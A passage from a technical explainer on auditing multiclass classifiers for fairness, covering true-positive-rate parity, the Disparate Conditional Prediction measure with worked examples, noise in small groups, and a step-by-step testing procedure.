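| Students, international or not | 0.416 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.192 |
| Students, gender and international status combined | 0.614 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.398 |

Testing every class in turn is safer than testing only one. Each one-vs-rest test includes that class's TPR gap, so the full set of tests will detect any large gap. But the tests can still miss differences between groups in the kinds of error, and those differences are what remains to be tested once a classifier meets TPR parity.

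Merging classes can also exaggerate a disparity. The difference in overall accuracy between women and men was 0.037 over all three census classes, but 0.125 when the two low-income classes were merged. After the merge, confusing one low-income class with the other no longer counts as a mistake. That probably raises women's accuracy more than men's, because fewer women in the data have high incomes.

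In another version of the test, Grazioso and colleagues trained a new two-class model for each comparison. For enrolled students, the gap between international and other students was 0.428, compared with 0.263 for the merged predictions. The new model recognised only 42% of enrolled students. Because the 0.428 gap comes from a different model, it is poor evidence about the three-class classifier that a university would use.

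The results for the smallest groups are probably mostly noise. International men make up 0.68% of the students, or about 30 of 4,424, so each test set contains about three of them, an average of one per class. A true-positive rate based on one person can only be 0 or 1, so it will differ widely from another group's rate even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Averaging over ten test sets doesn't help, because chance inflates the largest gap in each of them.

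Grazioso and colleagues also added synthetic training examples for the under-represented combinations of group and class. The gap for gender and international status combined rose from 0.614 to 0.900. This is weak evidence that the extra examples made the model less fair, since the test sets still contained only about three international men each. Calculating the gap from the pooled predictions of all ten test sets, which together include every student once, would give a better estimate. Even then, 30 international men spread over three classes are too few for a reliable result.

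Grazioso and colleagues publish only the largest gap over the whole matrix, so their experiments don't show how much of each gap comes from the diagonal. They do define separate measures for diagonal and off-diagonal entries, and include both in their open-source library, FairMetrics. An auditor of a classifier that meets TPR parity should report the two separately.

### Counting the people a classifier treats differently

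Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP), the unfairness measure of Sabato and colleagues, is a share of the population, so its meaning stays the same however many classes and groups there are. It treats the predictions for each group and true class as a mixture:

W^a[y,k] = (1 − η[a,y]) · B[y,k] + η[a,y] · N^a[y,k].

B is a baseline confusion matrix that all groups share, and N^a is a matrix that can differ between groups. η[a,y] is the share of group a's members in class y whose predictions come from N^a instead of B. DCP adds up these shares over the whole population, using the baseline that minimizes the total.

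For a given baseline, the smallest possible η[a,y] depends on the entry where the group's rate is lowest relative to the baseline:

η[a,y] = 1 − the smallest value of W^a[y,k] / B[y,k] over all k with B[y,k] > 0.

In the surgeon example, the rates for "surgeon", "physician" and "nurse" are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 for men, and 0.80, 0.02 and 0.18 for women. The overlap between the two rows is the smaller rate for each label: 0.80, 0.02 and 0.02, which add up to 0.84. If there are equally many male and female surgeons, dividing the overlap by 0.84 gives the best baseline, and η is 0.16 for both groups. The classifier then treats 16% of surgeons differently from the baseline, the same value as the row gap. With two groups, DCP cannot exceed the average row gap weighted by class size, because the overlap always provides such a baseline.

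The average of the groups' rows is a poor baseline. Here it is 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, which would give η = 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.80, five times too high. The averaged baseline also gave overestimates in the experiments of Sabato and colleagues. For one decision tree with three classes, it gave an estimate of 59.6%, while the true DCP was 1.85%.

DCP can also separate the two parts of the disparity. In the coarser record of Sabato and colleagues, which shows only whether each prediction was right, male and female surgeons have identical rows of 0.80 and 0.20, so DCP is zero. Merging labels never increases DCP, so the difference between the full DCP and the right-or-wrong DCP is the part of the disparity that TPR parity does not detect, and in this example TPR parity detects none of the disparity.

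#### With full confusion matrices

The right-or-wrong version is easy to calculate exactly, because the best baseline rate for each class is always 0, 1, or one of the groups' own rates. With more than two labels, no efficient exact method is known, so Sabato and colleagues report bounds. They get the upper bound by searching for a good baseline, first treating all labels but one as the same, then separating the others one at a time. They then improve the result with a series of linear programs.

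For seven of the 15 decision trees trained on the census data, the two bounds were practically equal. The tree with eight classes had the widest range: its DCP could be anywhere from 8.3% to 23.6%.

A rough range for DCP can be enough to compare models. On one three-class task, the decision tree had a DCP of 1.85%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar cases, had a DCP between 6.9% and 9.1%. Sampling noise can also inflate DCP when groups are small, so a permutation test is useful here too.

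#### Without confusion matrices

Sometimes an outside auditor knows only how common each true class and each predicted class is in every group. Under equalized odds, a single confusion matrix must convert every group's mix of true classes into its mix of predictions, and a linear program can check whether such a matrix exists. If none exists and the figures are accurate, the classifier violates equalized odds.

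For example, suppose that a third of each gender are surgeons, a third physicians and a third nurses, and that the classifier makes mistakes only on surgeons, with the rates given above. It then labels 34% of men and 39% of women as nurses. Since both genders have the same mix of true classes, these percentages would be equal if both had the same confusion matrix. The auditor can therefore detect the violation of equalized odds without seeing individual records, even though the classifier satisfies TPR parity.

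To measure how large the violation must be, Sabato and colleagues look for the smallest DCP consistent with the known shares. This minimum can be far below the true DCP. For a decision tree that predicted the type of labour in US births, with groups defined by who paid for the birth, the search found a minimum of 0.05%. The DCP calculated from the full confusion matrices was between 1.74% and 1.89%.

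The method has another weakness when a classifier meets TPR parity. The search may stop before it reaches the smallest value, so only the accompanying lower bound is guaranteed, and that bound uses only true-positive rates. If a classifier satisfies TPR parity exactly, its own confusion matrices are consistent with the known shares and have equal diagonals, so the bound is always zero. An auditor can still use the linear program to prove that equalized odds fails, but needs individual data to measure the size of the violation.

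### A testing procedure

A developer can combine these tools as follows.

1. **Set the limits before seeing the results.** These include the tolerance for TPR gaps, the minimum number of people per group and class, which errors to merge, and the largest acceptable remainder. If the costs of errors are known, the cost bound determines the last of these. For example, if errors cost between 1 and 4 and the developer will accept a difference of 0.15 in expected cost, the remainder may be at most 0.15 / 3 = 0.05.

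2. **Enforce TPR parity and test it on new people.** The developer should use one set of people to fit the correction, another to choose between versions of the model, and a third for the final test. Among many versions, the one with the smallest measured gap probably owes some of that result to luck, so its gap will tend to be larger in the final test.

3. **Report every class separately.** For each one, the report should give the number of people in each group, the true-positive rates, the signed TPR gap with an interval, the row gap and the remainder. Next to the remainder should stand the average value from shuffled data. With 100 surgeons of each gender in the example, that average would be about 0.025, so a measured remainder of 0.16 is clearly real. Publishing the full confusion matrices as counts lets others repeat the calculation with different measures.

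4. **Weight the errors by cost where possible.** The bound in step 1 assumes the worst case, so a class can exceed the limit on the remainder while its actual difference in expected cost is acceptable. The surgeon row fails on both counts, since its difference of 0.48 is more than three times the accepted 0.15.

5. **Add off-diagonal constraints to the classes that fail.** If the costs are known, one equation per class can equalize the expected cost. Otherwise the developer can equalize the merged kinds of error, or the whole row. With 28 classes and two groups, fully constraining three rows takes 28 + 3 × 26 = 106 equations, compared with 756 for equalized odds.

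6. **Test the new version on people who played no part in the earlier rounds.** Changing one row usually changes others, because the correction moves people between classes. A class that passed the first time can therefore fail the second.

The limits should also cover cases where the data don't show whether a class passes. If the limit on the remainder is 0.05 and its plausible values run from 0.02 to 0.09, a hospital should probably treat the class as failing until it has more data. A developer of software that sorts news articles by topic could reasonably wait for clearer evidence before adding constraints.
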